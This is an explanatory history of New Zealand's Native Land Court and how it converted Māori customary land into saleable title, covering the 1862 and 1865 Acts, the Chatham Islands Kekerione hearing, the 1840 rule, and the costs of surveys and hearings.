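# New Zealand's Native Land Court and the conversion of Māori land into saleable title

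## What did Māori hold before 1865, and why did the colony want to convert it?

New Zealand's colonial Parliament created the Native Land Court under statutes of 1862 and 1865. Its judges decided which Māori owned a piece of land under Māori custom, then gave those owners an English-style title, which they could sell. The court, called the Māori Land Court since 1947, still sits and is the country's oldest specialist court.

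British officials generally treated Māori as the owners of their land from the start of colonial rule in 1840. The court also assumed that Māori owned the land, since its job was to decide who owned each block under Māori custom. Yet within about two generations, Māori lost most of the land they still held in 1865, largely through legal sales. Part of the reason is that their rights in the land differed somewhat from those of a British landowner.

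Title is the legal right to a piece of land, or the document that proves that right. A Crown grant is a title issued by the state, and English law treated its holder as a full owner. Alienation is the legal term for any transfer of land from its owners, whether by sale, lease, mortgage or taking. In 1840 Māori had land and rules about it, but nobody had a Crown grant.

### Land under Māori custom

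Under Māori custom, groups at several levels had rights in the same land. From smallest to largest, these were the whānau, or extended family; the hapū, a kin group that held and managed land together; and the iwi, or wider tribe. The legal historian Richard Boast (2017), in *Māori Land and Land Tenure in New Zealand*, calls this pattern of overlapping groups typically Polynesian. A family might have the right to garden one plot and set eel traps in one stretch of stream, while cousins snared birds in the bush behind it and the hapū, through its chiefs, had authority over the whole. The right to use land was distinct from authority over it, and different people or groups often held the two. English law could also split up rights, but its usual idea of an owner was one person who could use the land, keep others out and sell it.

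A single family could not easily transfer land to an outsider permanently when other people also held rights in it. Such a transfer required the agreement of the community with authority over the land, so a careful buyer had to find out which community that was and who spoke for it.

It is hard to establish how uniform these rules were, because much of the written evidence is Native Land Court testimony from witnesses with land at stake. Brent Layton dismissed the court's records as useless for this purpose because European assumptions and political motives might have distorted them. Bryan Gilling, in *Engine of Destruction?*, his 1994 survey of the court's history, thinks this goes too far, since judges and rival claimants often tested the evidence rigorously. But he concedes that it is now very difficult to tell how widespread or clear-cut the principles that the court recognised had been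 in traditional Māori society.

Historians more widely agree that Māori and Europeans could sign the same deal and mean different things by it. Before 1840, missionaries, traders and speculators from New South Wales made land arrangements with chiefs. Nōpera Pana-kareao, a chief of Te Rarawa in the far north, set aside 1,000 acres at Kaitāia for the Church Missionary Society. According to Boast's *Te tango whenua*, an entry in the national online encyclopedia Te Ara, chiefs in such cases may have thought they were starting a shared relationship. They let Europeans settle in exchange for goods, and passed on particular rights that stayed subject to Māori rights in the same land. An English deed of sale, by contrast, was meant to end the seller's rights.

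### The Treaty and the single buyer

In 1840 chiefs and representatives of Queen Victoria signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Parliament later recited the Treaty's land clause at the start of the first Native Lands Act, the *Native Lands Act 1862*, which the government publishes online at New Zealand Legislation. The Queen guaranteed to the chiefs and tribes, and to their families and individuals, "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, whether held collectively or individually, for as long as they wished to keep them. The chiefs yielded to the Queen the exclusive right of pre-emption over any land they might wish to alienate.

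Under pre-emption, Māori who wanted to sell land could lawfully sell only to the Crown. Some historians have pointed to the profit in this arrangement, since the government could buy cheaply, resell at a higher price and use the difference to bring out more immigrants. Boast thinks the rule was more likely adopted because all British colonies worked this way and because officials meant it, at least in part, to protect Māori from private purchasers.

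In 1847 the colony's Supreme Court confirmed both Māori title and the Crown's exclusive right to buy it, in *R v Symonds*, a test case about an island that a settler had bought directly from Māori. Counsel argued that the Māori text of the Treaty gave the Crown only a first refusal, but the judges upheld the Crown's monopoly. One of them, Henry Chapman, added that native title deserved respect and that, at least in peacetime, nothing except the free consent of the Māori occupiers could extinguish it. Some lawyers disagreed, arguing that when the Crown acquired sovereignty it also acquired full ownership of the whole country, or at least of its "waste" land. But officials treated Māori title as extending over all of New Zealand, and usually bought it before granting land to settlers.

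The Crown bought a great deal of Māori land under pre-emption. Each purchase had a deed, usually in English and Māori, which recorded the area the Crown had acquired for cash and the reserves, or access to resources such as fish, that the sellers kept. Some deeds covered a few hectares and others thousands of square kilometres. Ngāi Tahu, the main iwi of the South Island, sold nearly all their land in a series of deeds between 1844 and 1864. Boast estimates that the government had acquired about two-thirds of the country in this way before the Native Land Court existed, including almost the whole South Island. Most of the remaining Māori land was in the North Island, where the politician J. C. Richmond put the unsold area at 22.6 million acres (roughly nine million hectares) in 1862.

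It is doubtful that the sellers understood these deeds as the Crown did, though their understanding probably varied by district. Boast thinks they understood very little in places such as Hawke's Bay, where people had no experience of buying and selling land, and perhaps more around Auckland, where they had dealt with Europeans for longer. Sellers usually expected to keep enough land to live on, but many reserves were tiny or inaccessible. Ngāi Tahu's grievance over their reserves lasted until a settlement in 1998.

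### Why pre-emption broke down

The Crown's profits from reselling Māori land gave lasting cause for resentment. In 1850 it paid £5,000 for 700 acres in what became suburban Auckland. Gilling recounts that it immediately sold a third of that land for £32,000, more than six times what it had paid for the whole, and eventually made £100,000 from the block. It had earlier bought 3,000 acres that became the city centre, and within nine months it resold 44 of them for £24,275. Settlement created some of this value, and officials told sellers that European neighbours would make their remaining land worth more. The government also spent the profit from the first Auckland sales on amenities for the new capital. But sellers could deal only with the Crown, so they had little power to bargain for a share of the increase.

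Settlers also disliked the monopoly, because they wanted to buy land directly rather than wait for a government official to buy it and resell it. In 1858 the New Zealand legislature passed an Act, the work of the minister C. W. Richmond, that would have ended pre-emption, but the Secretary of State for the Colonies in London disallowed it.

In 1859 a chief named Te Teira offered to sell the Crown a block of land at the mouth of the Waitara River in Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island. Wiremu Kīngi Te Rangitāke, the senior chief of the district, opposed the sale. The Governor, Thomas Gore Browne, accepted the offer anyway, reasoning that Te Teira and his party could sell their own land. The Crown, as the buyer, was deciding the old question of who could agree to a transfer. War broke out in Taranaki in 1860.

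Gilling calls the government's position invidious because it was both arbiter and defendant in the many complaints about its purchases. Ministers drew the same lesson from the war. Samuel Carpenter's *The Native Land Laws* (2019) quotes their explanations at length. Carpenter was writing for one side, since he prepared the study for the Crown's lawyers in a case before the Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into Māori claims against the Crown. Francis Dillon Bell, Native Minister in 1862, explained that regular tribunals would now determine who owned land under custom, a task the executive government had previously done itself. The British government had changed its position too. In June 1861 the colonial secretary, the Duke of Newcastle, told the incoming Governor, George Grey, that Britain would assent to any prudent plan for individualising native title and letting settlers buy directly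 from Māori, under proper safeguards.

A court was therefore a reasonable answer to part of a real problem. A body independent of the buyer might have prevented the Waitara purchase. But along with creating a court, the colonists decided to change the form of ownership and open the land to private sale, neither of which was necessary just to settle who owned what.

### The 1862 Act

Parliament passed the first Native Lands Act in September 1862. According to its preamble, which first recited the Treaty, defining Māori rights to land and then bringing them as close as possible to ownership under British law would "greatly promote the peaceful settlement of the Colony" and the advancement and civilisation of Māori. The Queen might therefore waive pre-emption "in favor of the Natives", which the preamble presented as a Crown concession for Māori benefit.

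The provisions that followed gave communities a substantial role. A "Tribe Community or Individuals" could apply to have their title ascertained, and the court could issue its certificate to any of them. Before the court issued a certificate, the Governor could reserve part of the land from sale for the future benefit of the owners and their descendants. A tribe with a certificate could propose its own plan for leasing, selling, dividing or occupying the land, and raise money under it for roads, mills, schools or churches. Bell described these clauses as a way for tribes to organise colonisation themselves.

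Named individuals could transfer their interest to anyone by sale, lease or exchange, but a tribe could not, because, as Bell put it, a tribe "cannot make a conveyance". English law had procedures for individuals or trustees to sign away land, but no ready way for a hapū to do so. A community that held a tribal certificate and wanted to deal with its land had to divide it, put it in the names of trustees, or get the Governor's approval for a plan. A certificate that named no more than twenty people could have the full force of a Crown grant once the Governor had signed and sealed it. There was no strong reason for choosing twenty. The lawyer and politician Henry Sewell, who had just left office as attorney-general, wanted a limit of six because he expected more names to cause hopeless confusion. Ministers replied that such a low limit would defeat one of the principal objects of the Bill.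 Carpenter interprets that object as drawing larger groups into titles that could change hands on the market.

The Act also showed how limited the existing recognition of Māori ownership was. Under a proviso, nothing in the Act made customary rights "cognisable or determinable" in the ordinary courts until a certificate had been issued. Māori owned the land, but the Act gave them no way to defend that ownership in an ordinary court while they held it by custom alone. Every private contract to buy, lease or occupy the land was also void until the certificate was issued.

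The government replaced its profit on resale with a tax. The purchaser paid a duty of 10 per cent of the price on the first sale after a certificate was issued, and 4 per cent on each later sale. Opponents of the Bill complained that the loss of pre-emption would drain the land-sales fund, which paid for public works and immigration.

Very little happened under this Act. The government was occupied with war in the Waikato, a second war in Taranaki, and the confiscation of land from Māori whom it called rebels, and the court worked only in a few places, chiefly Northland. There John Rogan, a former government land purchase officer, sat with a panel of Māori assessors, or lay judges, who weighed rival claims to a block for which a settler had already paid. Gilling believes the court was meant to work roughly this way, with local chiefs judging claims and awarding title under the resident magistrate's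 supervision. But the Act required only that a European magistrate preside and left the rest of the court's make-up and powers largely to the Governor, so officials could grant or withhold a panel of chiefs.

### The 1865 Act

In September 1865, a month before it replaced the 1862 Act, Parliament passed the *Native Rights Act 1865*. The preamble noted doubts about whether Māori were natural-born subjects of the Queen and whether her courts had jurisdiction over their persons and property. The Act declared that they were and that the courts had. It also directed Supreme Court judges to send disputed questions of customary title to the Native Land Court for trial. James FitzGerald, the minister in charge, argued that there was no use in applying British law to Māori if it did not reach their land. The Act formally placed Māori and settlers under one legal system, with a special court for customary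 title.

The second Native Lands Act followed on 30 October. Francis Dart Fenton drafted it and became the first chief judge of the court it created, which gave him unusual influence over both the rules and their use. Fenton spoke Māori fluently and guarded his independence from the government. His court was a formal court of record, which kept a permanent record of its proceedings and made decisions that bound the parties. The judges drew salaries and held office during good behaviour, like judges of the superior courts. According to Te Ara's *Native Lands Act 1865*, a presiding judge gave judgment with two Māori assessors. The assessors, unlike the judges, held office at the government's pleasure. Juries remained possible. *The Native Lands Act, 1865*, in the New Zealand Electronic Text Collection, lists several clauses on forming one. But a professional judge, rather than a panel of local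 chiefs, now had the central role in the court.

To convert customary land into saleable title, the Native Land Court first investigated who owned a block, then issued a certificate of title to the people it found to be the owners. They took the certificate to the Governor, who issued a Crown grant. They could then sell the land, lease it, borrow against it or go on living there.

The 1865 preamble replaced mention of the Treaty with four practical purposes: to consolidate the law on land still under Māori custom, to find out who the owners were, to "encourage the extinction" of the customs while converting such ownership into titles from the Crown, and to regulate inheritance. In 1862 Parliament had written of making Māori ownership resemble British ownership, but it now proposed to do away with the Māori form.

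Gilling and Carpenter disagree about how significant the change was. Gilling thinks expediency replaced relatively high-minded aims, and suggests that five years of war had exhausted the colonists' patience. Carpenter, like the historian Don Loveridge, concludes that the two Acts differed mostly in emphasis. FitzGerald introduced the 1865 Bill as an amendment that carried out the policy of 1862, and members hardly debated it, although they had argued about the 1862 Bill at length.

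Carpenter has the stronger argument about the basic aim. The 1862 Act recited the Treaty, but it was already meant to enable sale on an open market, as shown by the clause that let certificate-holders sell to anyone. However, the differences between the Acts that he treats as matters of emphasis were the ones that affected the community. Under the 1865 Act, any individual Māori could apply without naming the tribe or anyone else with an interest. The court could put a tribe on the title only if the block was larger than 5,000 acres, and Boast reports that it did so very rarely. Otherwise it had to name individuals, up to a maximum of ten. Boast concludes that Māori land tenure stayed much the same under the 1862 Act but soon changed all over the country under the 1865 Act.

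### What the colonists wanted

Many of the colonists who backed these laws believed they were doing Māori a favour. Frederick Weld, a minister in 1861, argued that people without individual title had no motive to improve their land and so could not use it to progress. Bell told Parliament that Māori who accepted British law would "infallibly themselves become wealthy men". J. C. Richmond valued the unsold North Island at £2,825,000, or two shillings and sixpence an acre, and saw this as wealth that the colony was placing in Māori hands. Grey wanted Māori to have as good a title as Europeans had, and to get the value of the land when they sold or rented it.

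This humanitarianism was also harsh, since civilising Māori meant, among other things, breaking up communal life. C. W. Richmond held that the colonists "must first civilize the Natives" if they wished to extend colonisation. Gilling observes that the same legislation served both generous and acquisitive aims. Individual title was supposed to make Māori into improving farmers and also into willing sellers, and members could support the Bill without choosing between the two. In the 1862 debates, they talked about selling and leasing land. Carpenter finds little sign that they thought about it as security for farm loans, which is odd if they had Māori farmers chiefly in mind.

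Some Māori also had reasons to want a change. They had seen the Crown resell their land for more than it had paid them, and competition among buyers promised higher prices. A secure title also appealed after Waitara, because it might stop the government from buying a community's land from the wrong people. These wishes are part of the court's history, which was not only one of harm to Māori. But wanting a fair price and a secure title did not amount to asking for this particular Act, and no Māori sat in the Parliament that passed either Act.

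The colonists' ideas were not unique to New Zealand. Boast places the Native Lands Acts among the liberal land reforms of the age, whose supporters associated freehold property with liberty and progress, and customary tenure with despotism and poverty. Britain's Parliament had enclosed the common lands, and Spain passed a similar law in 1855. He considers the closest parallel to be the Ley Lerdo, which Mexico's liberal government enacted in June 1856. It forced the land of corporations, including the Catholic Church and indigenous towns, onto the market. According to its preamble, the country lacked prosperity because so much land did not circulate freely.

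The comparison makes it easier to believe that the New Zealand reformers were sincere, since educated liberals on several continents held the same theory. But much of the Mexican Church land, Boast notes, went to wealthy ranchers and estate owners, and the peasants who had worked it ended up far worse off. Land that can be freely sold tends to go to whoever has the money to buy it, and in New Zealand in 1865 those people were seldom Māori.

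In a speech of August 1870, Sewell said the land laws had two great objects, to bring Māori land within the reach of colonisation and to achieve the "detribalization of the Natives", by which he meant destroying the communism on which he thought their society rested. Historians often cite these words as evidence of motive and attach them to the passing of the 1865 Act. Carpenter shows that Sewell was in fact supporting a Bill against fraud in land dealings, and was worried about communities that had become paupers because their representatives on the title had sold. In 1862 he had opposed having a court rule on native title at all. The quotation is one politician's account after the event, so it cannot establish what Parliament as a whole meant in 1865. But it is a considered account by a man who had been close to the legislation from the start, and Carpenter allows that it may fairly capture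 the laws' central purpose of granting individual property rights.

T. W. Lewis, the long-serving under-secretary of the Native Department, was blunter. In an 1891 statement that Gilling quotes from the parliamentary papers, he said the whole object of appointing the court had been "to enable alienation for settlement". Unless it achieved that, he said, it served no good purpose and Māori would be better off without it, because their own customs would produce a fairer occupation of the land without outside intervention. Lewis was speaking a quarter of a century after the Act, as an official of a government that was still buying Māori land on a large scale, so his words are better evidence of how officials understood the court in practice than of what each member of Parliament hoped for in 1862. But they fit the statutes, under which Māori families needed a certificate to sell, lease or borrow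 on their land, but not to live, garden or fish on it.

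## How did the court decide who owned a block, and what did a hearing cost?

Even a family with no plans to sell could not safely ignore the Native Land Court, because once one person had applied, the judges decided who owned the whole block, including land that belonged to people who had never applied.

### From application to Crown grant

The Kekerione block on the Chatham Islands, which the court heard in 1870, illustrates the process. The islands lie about 900 kilometres east of the South Island. Moriori, a Polynesian people culturally distinct from mainland Māori, had lived there for about five centuries when two Māori groups from Taranaki, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived in 1835 on a chartered British trading ship. They killed many Moriori and enslaved the rest. At the hearing, Ngāti Mutunga asked for title to Kekerione, nearly 40,000 acres, and Moriori opposed them. Boast (2010),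 in *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court*, printed the judgments for the first time, with much of the testimony.

A case began with an application. Under the New Zealand Gazette's *Native Land Court Rules* of 1867, an applicant could use a standard form or any other paper showing an intention to claim a defined piece of land. Riseborough and Hutton (1997), in *The Crown's Engagement with Customary Tenure in the Nineteenth Century*, point out that a few willing sellers could start a case, and that everyone else then had to go to court too or lose their place on the title. According to Te Ara's *Native Lands Acts 1862 and 1865*, speculators often persuaded individuals to sell before the other owners had heard of the deal. These deals had no legal force until the court issued a certificate, so both buyer and seller had a reason to bring the land before the court.

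The block then had to be surveyed, because Fenton, the chief judge, refused to hear a case without an adequate plan of the land. In 1865 the court dismissed the first claims at Rotorua because nobody had surveyed the land, and it heard none there until the 1880s. On the Chathams, Māori hired a surveyor named Ford. A survey could start a quarrel. At Te Matarae, also on the Chathams, a rival claimant named Apitia Punga pulled up the survey pegs, and the man who had commissioned the survey put them back.

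The court then gave public notice of the claim and the sitting, in Māori in a government paper called the *Kahiti* and in the provincial gazette. The Wellington Provincial Gazette's *Schedule of Native land claims*, from 1870, lists claims to several places near Kaingaroa in the Chathams. Instead of describing the boundaries, it refers readers to maps they could inspect at the Native Office in Wellington, several hundred kilometres from the Chathams by sea.

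In June 1870 the court sat for eight days at Waitangi, the main settlement in the Chatham Islands, not the Waitangi where chiefs first signed the Treaty. John Rogan, the former land purchase officer, presided with a Māori assessor, Charles Wirikake. Wī Naera Pomare, who led for Ngāti Mutunga, handed in a list of owners and, when asked, said it included no Moriori. He testified that his people had taken the island "by the power of my arm" and had occupied it ever since. He was speaking for the group, as he had been a small child near Wellington at the time of the invasion. Ngamunangapaoa Karaka handed in a rival list for Moriori. He claimed through his ancestor Koke and named the canoes that had brought the first settlers.

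The judge, the assessor and the opposing party could all question a witness. The assessor, Wirikake, questioned both sides closely, which is one reason Boast rejects the idea that assessors were nonentities. Ngāti Mutunga cross-examined the Moriori witnesses, but Moriori did not cross-examine Ngāti Mutunga's. Other Māori litigants became very good at cross-examination. In the Tāhora No. 2 case of 1889, which concerned 213,000 acres, chiefs from the Urewera and Gisborne districts cross-examined the claimant, Tauha Nikora, over ten days, and the exchange fills 98 pages of the minutes. Closing addresses followed the evidence. Under the *Native Land Court Rules*, the claimant spoke last against a rival, but the Crown spoke last whenever it took part.

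Rogan gave judgment for Ngāti Mutunga on 23 June. Judges usually wrote and read their decisions in English, and an interpreter translated them into Māori. The court then filled in formal orders, which gave the decision legal force, and issued a certificate of title. The court could also restrict sale. Rogan set aside at least 600 acres of Kekerione for Moriori and made that land inalienable, meaning its owners could not sell it.

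### The grounds of claim

The statute required judges to follow Māori custom but did not define it. Gilling explains that, in practice, they recognised four grounds of claim, or *take*: discovery of the land by an ancestor, descent from someone whose right others had accepted, an open gift from an owner, and conquest. Claims by discovery usually merged into claims by descent. Whichever ground it used, a group also had to show that it had continued to occupy or use the land, a principle known as *ahi kā*, or keeping one's fires burning.

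Occupation often decided the case. In an 1891 judgment on the Ōmahu block, Chief Judge Seth-Smith held that possession which began before 1840 and had continued since raised a very strong presumption of ownership. He thought one clear act of ownership outweighed any amount of traditional lore. This makes sense as a rule of proof, because a judge can check a garden or a house more easily than a genealogy. The rule probably helped people who lived on a block more than those who came for eels or birds, although use of resources could count too.

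The form of the court's rulings changed custom more than the grounds for them did. The court had to reduce the overlapping rights in a place to a single list of owners, and each person was either listed or excluded.

Historians disagree about how badly the judges distorted custom in other ways. Riseborough and Hutton argue that the judges decided for themselves what custom was, and that this judge-made law then governed the court. Alan Ward, one of the court's best-known critics, marvelled at the judges' confidence, "or temerity". Boast answers that many of the judges had experience of Māori society, and that the court saw itself as applying Māori law. He also thinks the historian Grant Young has disproved the belief that judges rigidly applied a short list of grounds, though he accepts that they sometimes did so, including on the Chathams.

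Both sides could be right, since a judge who understood custom well still had the power to fix it. The more serious problem was that outsiders could rarely check one decision against another. Fenton wanted the court to build up a body of precedent, but the judges seldom compared their rulings, and the collection he published in 1879 contained only nineteen decisions. According to *Maori Customs*, a 1905 press report, the Chief Justice complained that valuable property depended on whatever the Native Land Court said was custom at any given time, and he wanted Parliament to codify custom.

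### The 1840 rule

Land had changed hands many times, so the judges also had to choose a date at which to determine its ownership. They chose 1840, when British government began. The fullest early explanation came from the Compensation Court, a sister court with almost the same judges, which heard claims from "loyal" Māori whose land the government had confiscated. Ruling on the Ōakura block in Taranaki in 1866, its judges said it was absolutely necessary to fix some point at which titles were settled. The British had not come "to improve Maori titles", they said, or to restore people to land they had lost or abandoned before then.

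The Native Land Court had applied the same idea in Hawke's Bay three months earlier. Two chiefs, Tareha and Karaitiana Takamoana, claimed the Heretaunga block partly on the grounds that they had driven out their rival Te Hapuku in 1857, but the court refused to count a conquest made after the Treaty. Gifts and inheritance after 1840 still counted. Fenton defended the rule in his 1869 Ōrākei judgment, arguing that if later occupation could create a title, the court would penalise tribes that had obeyed the law by not using force against intruders.

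This is a good argument for a cut-off date, but 1840 followed two decades in which groups with muskets had driven others from their homes. Many Taranaki people had fled south from northern raids in the 1820s and 1830s. Hundreds of them lost their claims in the Compensation Court because they had not stayed in possession since 1840. Before 1840, people who had lost land might have returned or won it back. The court treated the result of the most recent fighting as permanent, which Gilling describes as fossilising the situation of the late 1830s.

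The conquest of the Chathams took place five years before the cut-off. Rakataau, a Ngāti Mutunga witness, told the court that his people had caught every Moriori and killed those who ran away, "in accordance with our custom". Karaka did not deny the conquest. He testified that the invaders had killed about 300 Moriori and kept the rest in servitude. He said that when Moriori asked for small plots of their own, their masters told them to work the masters' plots alongside them instead. When the masters leased land to European sheep and cattle farmers, they promised Moriori a share of the rent but paid them none.

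Rogan found that Ngāti Mutunga had conquered the island, stayed there and never given any of it back. He accepted that Moriori had cultivated land all along, but called this a "permissive right", meaning that they did so with the conquerors' permission. Cultivation was the court's usual proof of rightful possession, but Moriori could not use theirs as proof because they had been slaves.

The court awarded about 171,000 acres across five blocks to Māori and 4,100 to Moriori, based on the Waitangi Tribunal's later table of the awards. It also dismissed every Moriori claim to Pitt Island, the second-largest island in the group. The *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* puts the Moriori share at less than 3 per cent, when just under 100 Moriori and only about 20 Māori lived on the islands. Some of the Māori claimants had returned from Taranaki for the hearing.

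Gilling and Boast both wrote research reports for the Waitangi Tribunal's inquiry into the case. Gilling's was for a Moriori trust board, and Boast gave evidence for Ngāti Mutunga. Gilling mainly objects that the court applied Māori custom to Moriori, who had their own. According to Te Tari Whakatau, the government office for Treaty settlements, Moriori custom did not recognise conquest as a way to gain land. Moriori told the court that resisting with violence would have been wrong.

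Boast agrees that the injustice is hard to dispute, but he explains why Ngāti Mutunga would not share the land. They had lost nearly all their ancestral land in Taranaki to confiscation, and the Compensation Court had then used the 1840 rule to reject their claims because they were absentees. In the Chathams, the same rule gave them the land. This history helps explain their conduct, but it does less to justify the court's. Boast is more convincing when he questions the Waitangi Tribunal's belief that a panel of Māori judges would have decided differently, since chiefs in 1870 might well have shared Ngāti Mutunga's view of conquest. But Gilling's objection would also apply to a panel of mainland chiefs.

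The judge and assessor reached their decision by following the court's ordinary rules, not under pressure from the government. The government had no policy for the Chathams and bought no land there, and Boast finds hardly any sign that it was interested in the islands.

### Why absence was fatal

The Native Land Court gave judgments *in rem*, which are rulings about a thing, in this case a block of land, that bind everyone. An ordinary judgment, such as one over a debt, binds only the people in the case. Once the court had named the owners of a block, anyone else's customary right in it ended, even if that person had never heard of the case.

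The title was final because it would be worth little if a stranger could turn up later with a better claim. This protected the owners on the certificate but shut out any rightful owner the court had missed. The ordinary courts could not help, because the Native Rights Act required the Supreme Court to treat the Native Land Court's findings as conclusive on both fact and custom.

Ngāti Tama had taken part in the conquest of the Chathams, but almost all of them had returned to Taranaki by 1870. They sent nobody to the hearing, which Boast calls a mystery. The judges awarded them nothing, though they would presumably have recognised Ngāti Tama's share of the conquest if anyone had come to claim it. In 1882 Ngāti Tama claimed their old territory at Poutama in north Taranaki. The court gave it to Ngāti Maniapoto, holding that Ngāti Tama had been defeated and had abandoned the land. This left Ngāti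 Tama with no legally recognised land in either place.

Others stayed away because they did not hear of a sitting in time. The people who lived on the Owhaoko-Kaimanawa blocks, in high country east of present-day Waiouru, had two days' notice of a sitting in Hastings. Gilling reports that this was part of why they were later allowed a rehearing. For years the court sat only in a few European towns, so attending could mean a long journey with elders and witnesses.

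It is not clear how often the court went ahead without people who should have been there. Boast finds that judges routinely adjourned cases because Māori were not ready, had to get back to their crops or could not attend, whereas older histories assumed that the court regularly proceeded without them. Te Ara's *Problems with the Land Court*, which Boast also wrote, says a little more cautiously that the court "sometimes" granted adjournments. These findings should correct the picture of judges who did not care who attended. But adjournments helped only people whose absence the court knew about. An owner who had never heard of the case could not ask for one, and would seldom have left any trace in the record.

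The remedy for a wrong decision was a rehearing, which the chief judge had to approve. He was sometimes so reluctant to grant one that Parliament had to intervene. There was no separate appeal court until 1894.

From 1880 people had more reason to keep watch, because a new Act let the court give effect to agreements reached outside it. This could spare everyone a long hearing, but it also let a few people swear that they had an agreement, wait while the judge called for objectors, and take the land if nobody answered. E. G. B. Moss, a lawyer who wrote a book on native land in 1888, described a large and valuable block that the court had awarded to 400 people in 1882. The next year four people obtained it through such an agreement, which was fraudulent. Moss wrote that the judge could not have known, because a court "cannot undertake to protect absentees".

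One application therefore forced every other claimant to choose between spending money and time defending land they already held and staying home at the risk of losing it. Communities that boycotted the court on principle ran the same risk. The applicant did not have to compensate the other claimants, and might be risking little if a speculator was covering the expenses.

### Evidence only from the witness stand

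Fenton held that judges could consider only the evidence presented in court. They did not make their own inquiries, and technically a judge could not even use his personal knowledge of a district. English civil courts normally work this way, but it meant that the court took no account of an owner whom no witness mentioned. It also left rival claimants to expose lies.

Cross-examination did not always expose false testimony. In 1873 the court heard the Horowhenua block, on the coast north of Wellington, which Muaūpoko and Ngāti Raukawa both claimed. The key Muaūpoko witness was Keepa Te Rangihiwinui, a military leader also known as Major Kemp. He later told an official inquiry, without remorse, that he had committed perjury. He said he did it out of friendship with a former ally, to advance his tribe over its rivals, and because the witnesses had agreed to tell one prepared story. Cross-examination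 works by finding contradictions between witnesses, so it is weakest when they have agreed beforehand on what to say.

The court put only Keepa's name on the front of the certificate and listed 106 other people on the back, which did not make them legal owners. In 1886 Keepa proposed a division of the block, and the judge approved it without inquiring into who owned what, because he believed he could only confirm a voluntary agreement. "The Court was told to mind its own business", he said later. The dispute went on to the Native Appellate Court, a royal commission and, several times, the Supreme Court, and the parties spent thousands of pounds on lawyers.

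Moss wanted to replace the court with a commission that could look for evidence itself. According to Te Ara's *Surveying and other costs, 1880–1900*, an official commission under the politicians William Rees and James Carroll made a similar proposal in 1891. Under this proposal, the court would receive a report setting out tribal and hapū boundaries and listing the owners before it considered a block. That would have given an absent owner some chance of appearing in the record.

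Brent Layton dismissed the court's minutes as useless evidence of custom, while Gilling defended them. Perjury makes the minutes harder to trust, since witnesses had good reason to lie. Rogan once wrote that claimants at Wairoa lied with an effrontery unparalleled "even in a Native Land Court". Keith Pickens, a historian who wrote reports for the Crown's lawyers, adds that the minutes are normally English notes of evidence given in Māori, and that nobody can now check the translation. The clerks also left things out. When Hirawanu Tapu addressed the court for Moriori on the Chathams, the minutes recorded only that the judge "did not wish this statement taken down".

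Boast, however, considers the minute books by far the largest and best-preserved body of original material from any nineteenth-century New Zealand court. Some judges' private notebooks also survive, and in one a judge has written "nonsense" beside a lawyer's argument. Gilling argues that the minutes require great caution as evidence of custom but are much better evidence of how the court behaved. They usually show who attended, whether anyone tested the claims, and whether the judge dealt with a block in a few minutes.

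### What a survey cost

The Māori claimants paid for the survey. In forested country, surveyors had to cut a line four feet wide through the bush and over steep hills, and measure it with a chain. The surveyors also had to attend court when the judge considered the block, and they charged for that.

A survey often cost 20 per cent or more of a block's value, according to one Te Ara entry, and up to 20–25 per cent, according to Te Ara's entry on the court's problems. Neither entry cites a study for its figure, so both figures are worth checking against actual bills.

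Suppose a hapū owns 1,000 acres worth five shillings an acre, or £250 in total at twenty shillings to the pound. If the survey costs £50 and the hapū has no cash, it must sell 200 acres, a fifth of the block, to pay the surveyor. That leaves 800 acres, less whatever it sells to cover the other costs.

Gilling found several actual survey charges in the court's records for Hawke's Bay in 1868. The table compares them with the same assumed price of five shillings an acre.

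| Size of block | Survey charge | Land needed to pay it | Share of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 acres | £10 | 40 acres | 41% |
| 500 acres | £18 2s 6d | 72.5 acres | 14.5% |
| 700 acres | £28 | 112 acres | 16% |
| 3,960 acres | £51 | 204 acres | 5% |

Small blocks cost far more per acre to survey than large ones. The price of land affects the shares in the table just as much. Each share would double if the land was worth half a crown (two shillings and sixpence) an acre, J. C. Richmond's average for the unsold North Island in 1862. Hawke's Bay was valuable, open country, so the true shares there were probably lower than the table suggests. In remote forest, surveys cost more and land was cheaper. At Pouākani, south-west of the Waikato River, the owners of 113,000 acres lost 20,000 acres, nearly 18 per cent, to survey charges and other costs in 1887. The figure of 20 per cent is therefore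 believable for poor land and small blocks, but this evidence does not support it as a national average.

Owners sometimes paid for poor surveys. The government created the post of Inspector of Surveys in 1867, largely because many plans were little more than vague sketches. The titles at Pouākani were based on partial surveys, and when Gilling wrote in 1994, some of the land still had no full survey, so its owners could not register their title.

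Under the 1865 Act, the court could sometimes dispense with a survey, divide its cost among the parties or let people defer their fees, according to a list of the Act's clauses in the New Zealand Electronic Text Collection. Later laws at times allowed a sketch plan, which was cheaper but could give the wrong area for the block.

When owners could not pay for a survey, the court could grant a survey lien, a charge on the block that secured the surveyor's unpaid bill. It could also give the surveyor the Crown grant to hold until the owners had paid him. From 1873 it could order that part of a block go to the Crown to cover unpaid fees and money the government had advanced. Surveyors were often in financial difficulty themselves. Some waited months or years for their money and had to sell their claims to moneylenders at a heavy discount. Surveyors raised their prices to allow for the delay and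 pressed owners to sell their land.

A surveyor could also sue in the Supreme Court, which added legal costs to the debt. In 1871 Colonel T. M. Haultain reported to Parliament on the case of Ngakapa Whanaunga, who had commissioned a survey because he expected to sell to a European. The sale fell through, and the surveyor sued him for £560. Costs brought the total to £1,000. Whanaunga borrowed £400 on a mortgage and offered a town section, which earned him £87 a year in rent, as security for the rest. The section sold at a court-ordered auction for £35, less than five months' rent, and he still owed most of the balance. Haultain thought Māori were paying at least double what Europeans would have paid for the same work.

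### Fees, lawyers and weeks in town

The court charged £1 for investigating a title, £1 for the certificate and £1 for the Crown grant. These fees were the same whatever the size of the block, so they mattered little on a large one. On one Hawke's Bay block of 18 acres, the fees and the surveyor's charge for attending came to £4 1s, while the whole block would have been worth £4 10s at five shillings an acre.

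Lawyers could cost far more. Parliament banned them from the court between 1873 and 1878 and again between 1883 and 1886, although Māori could still consult them outside it. Some Māori groups had reportedly asked for lawyers, while others petitioned to have the ban restored. People without a lawyer could do badly against a better-prepared opponent. Boast, himself a lawyer, suspects that Moriori would have done much better with one.

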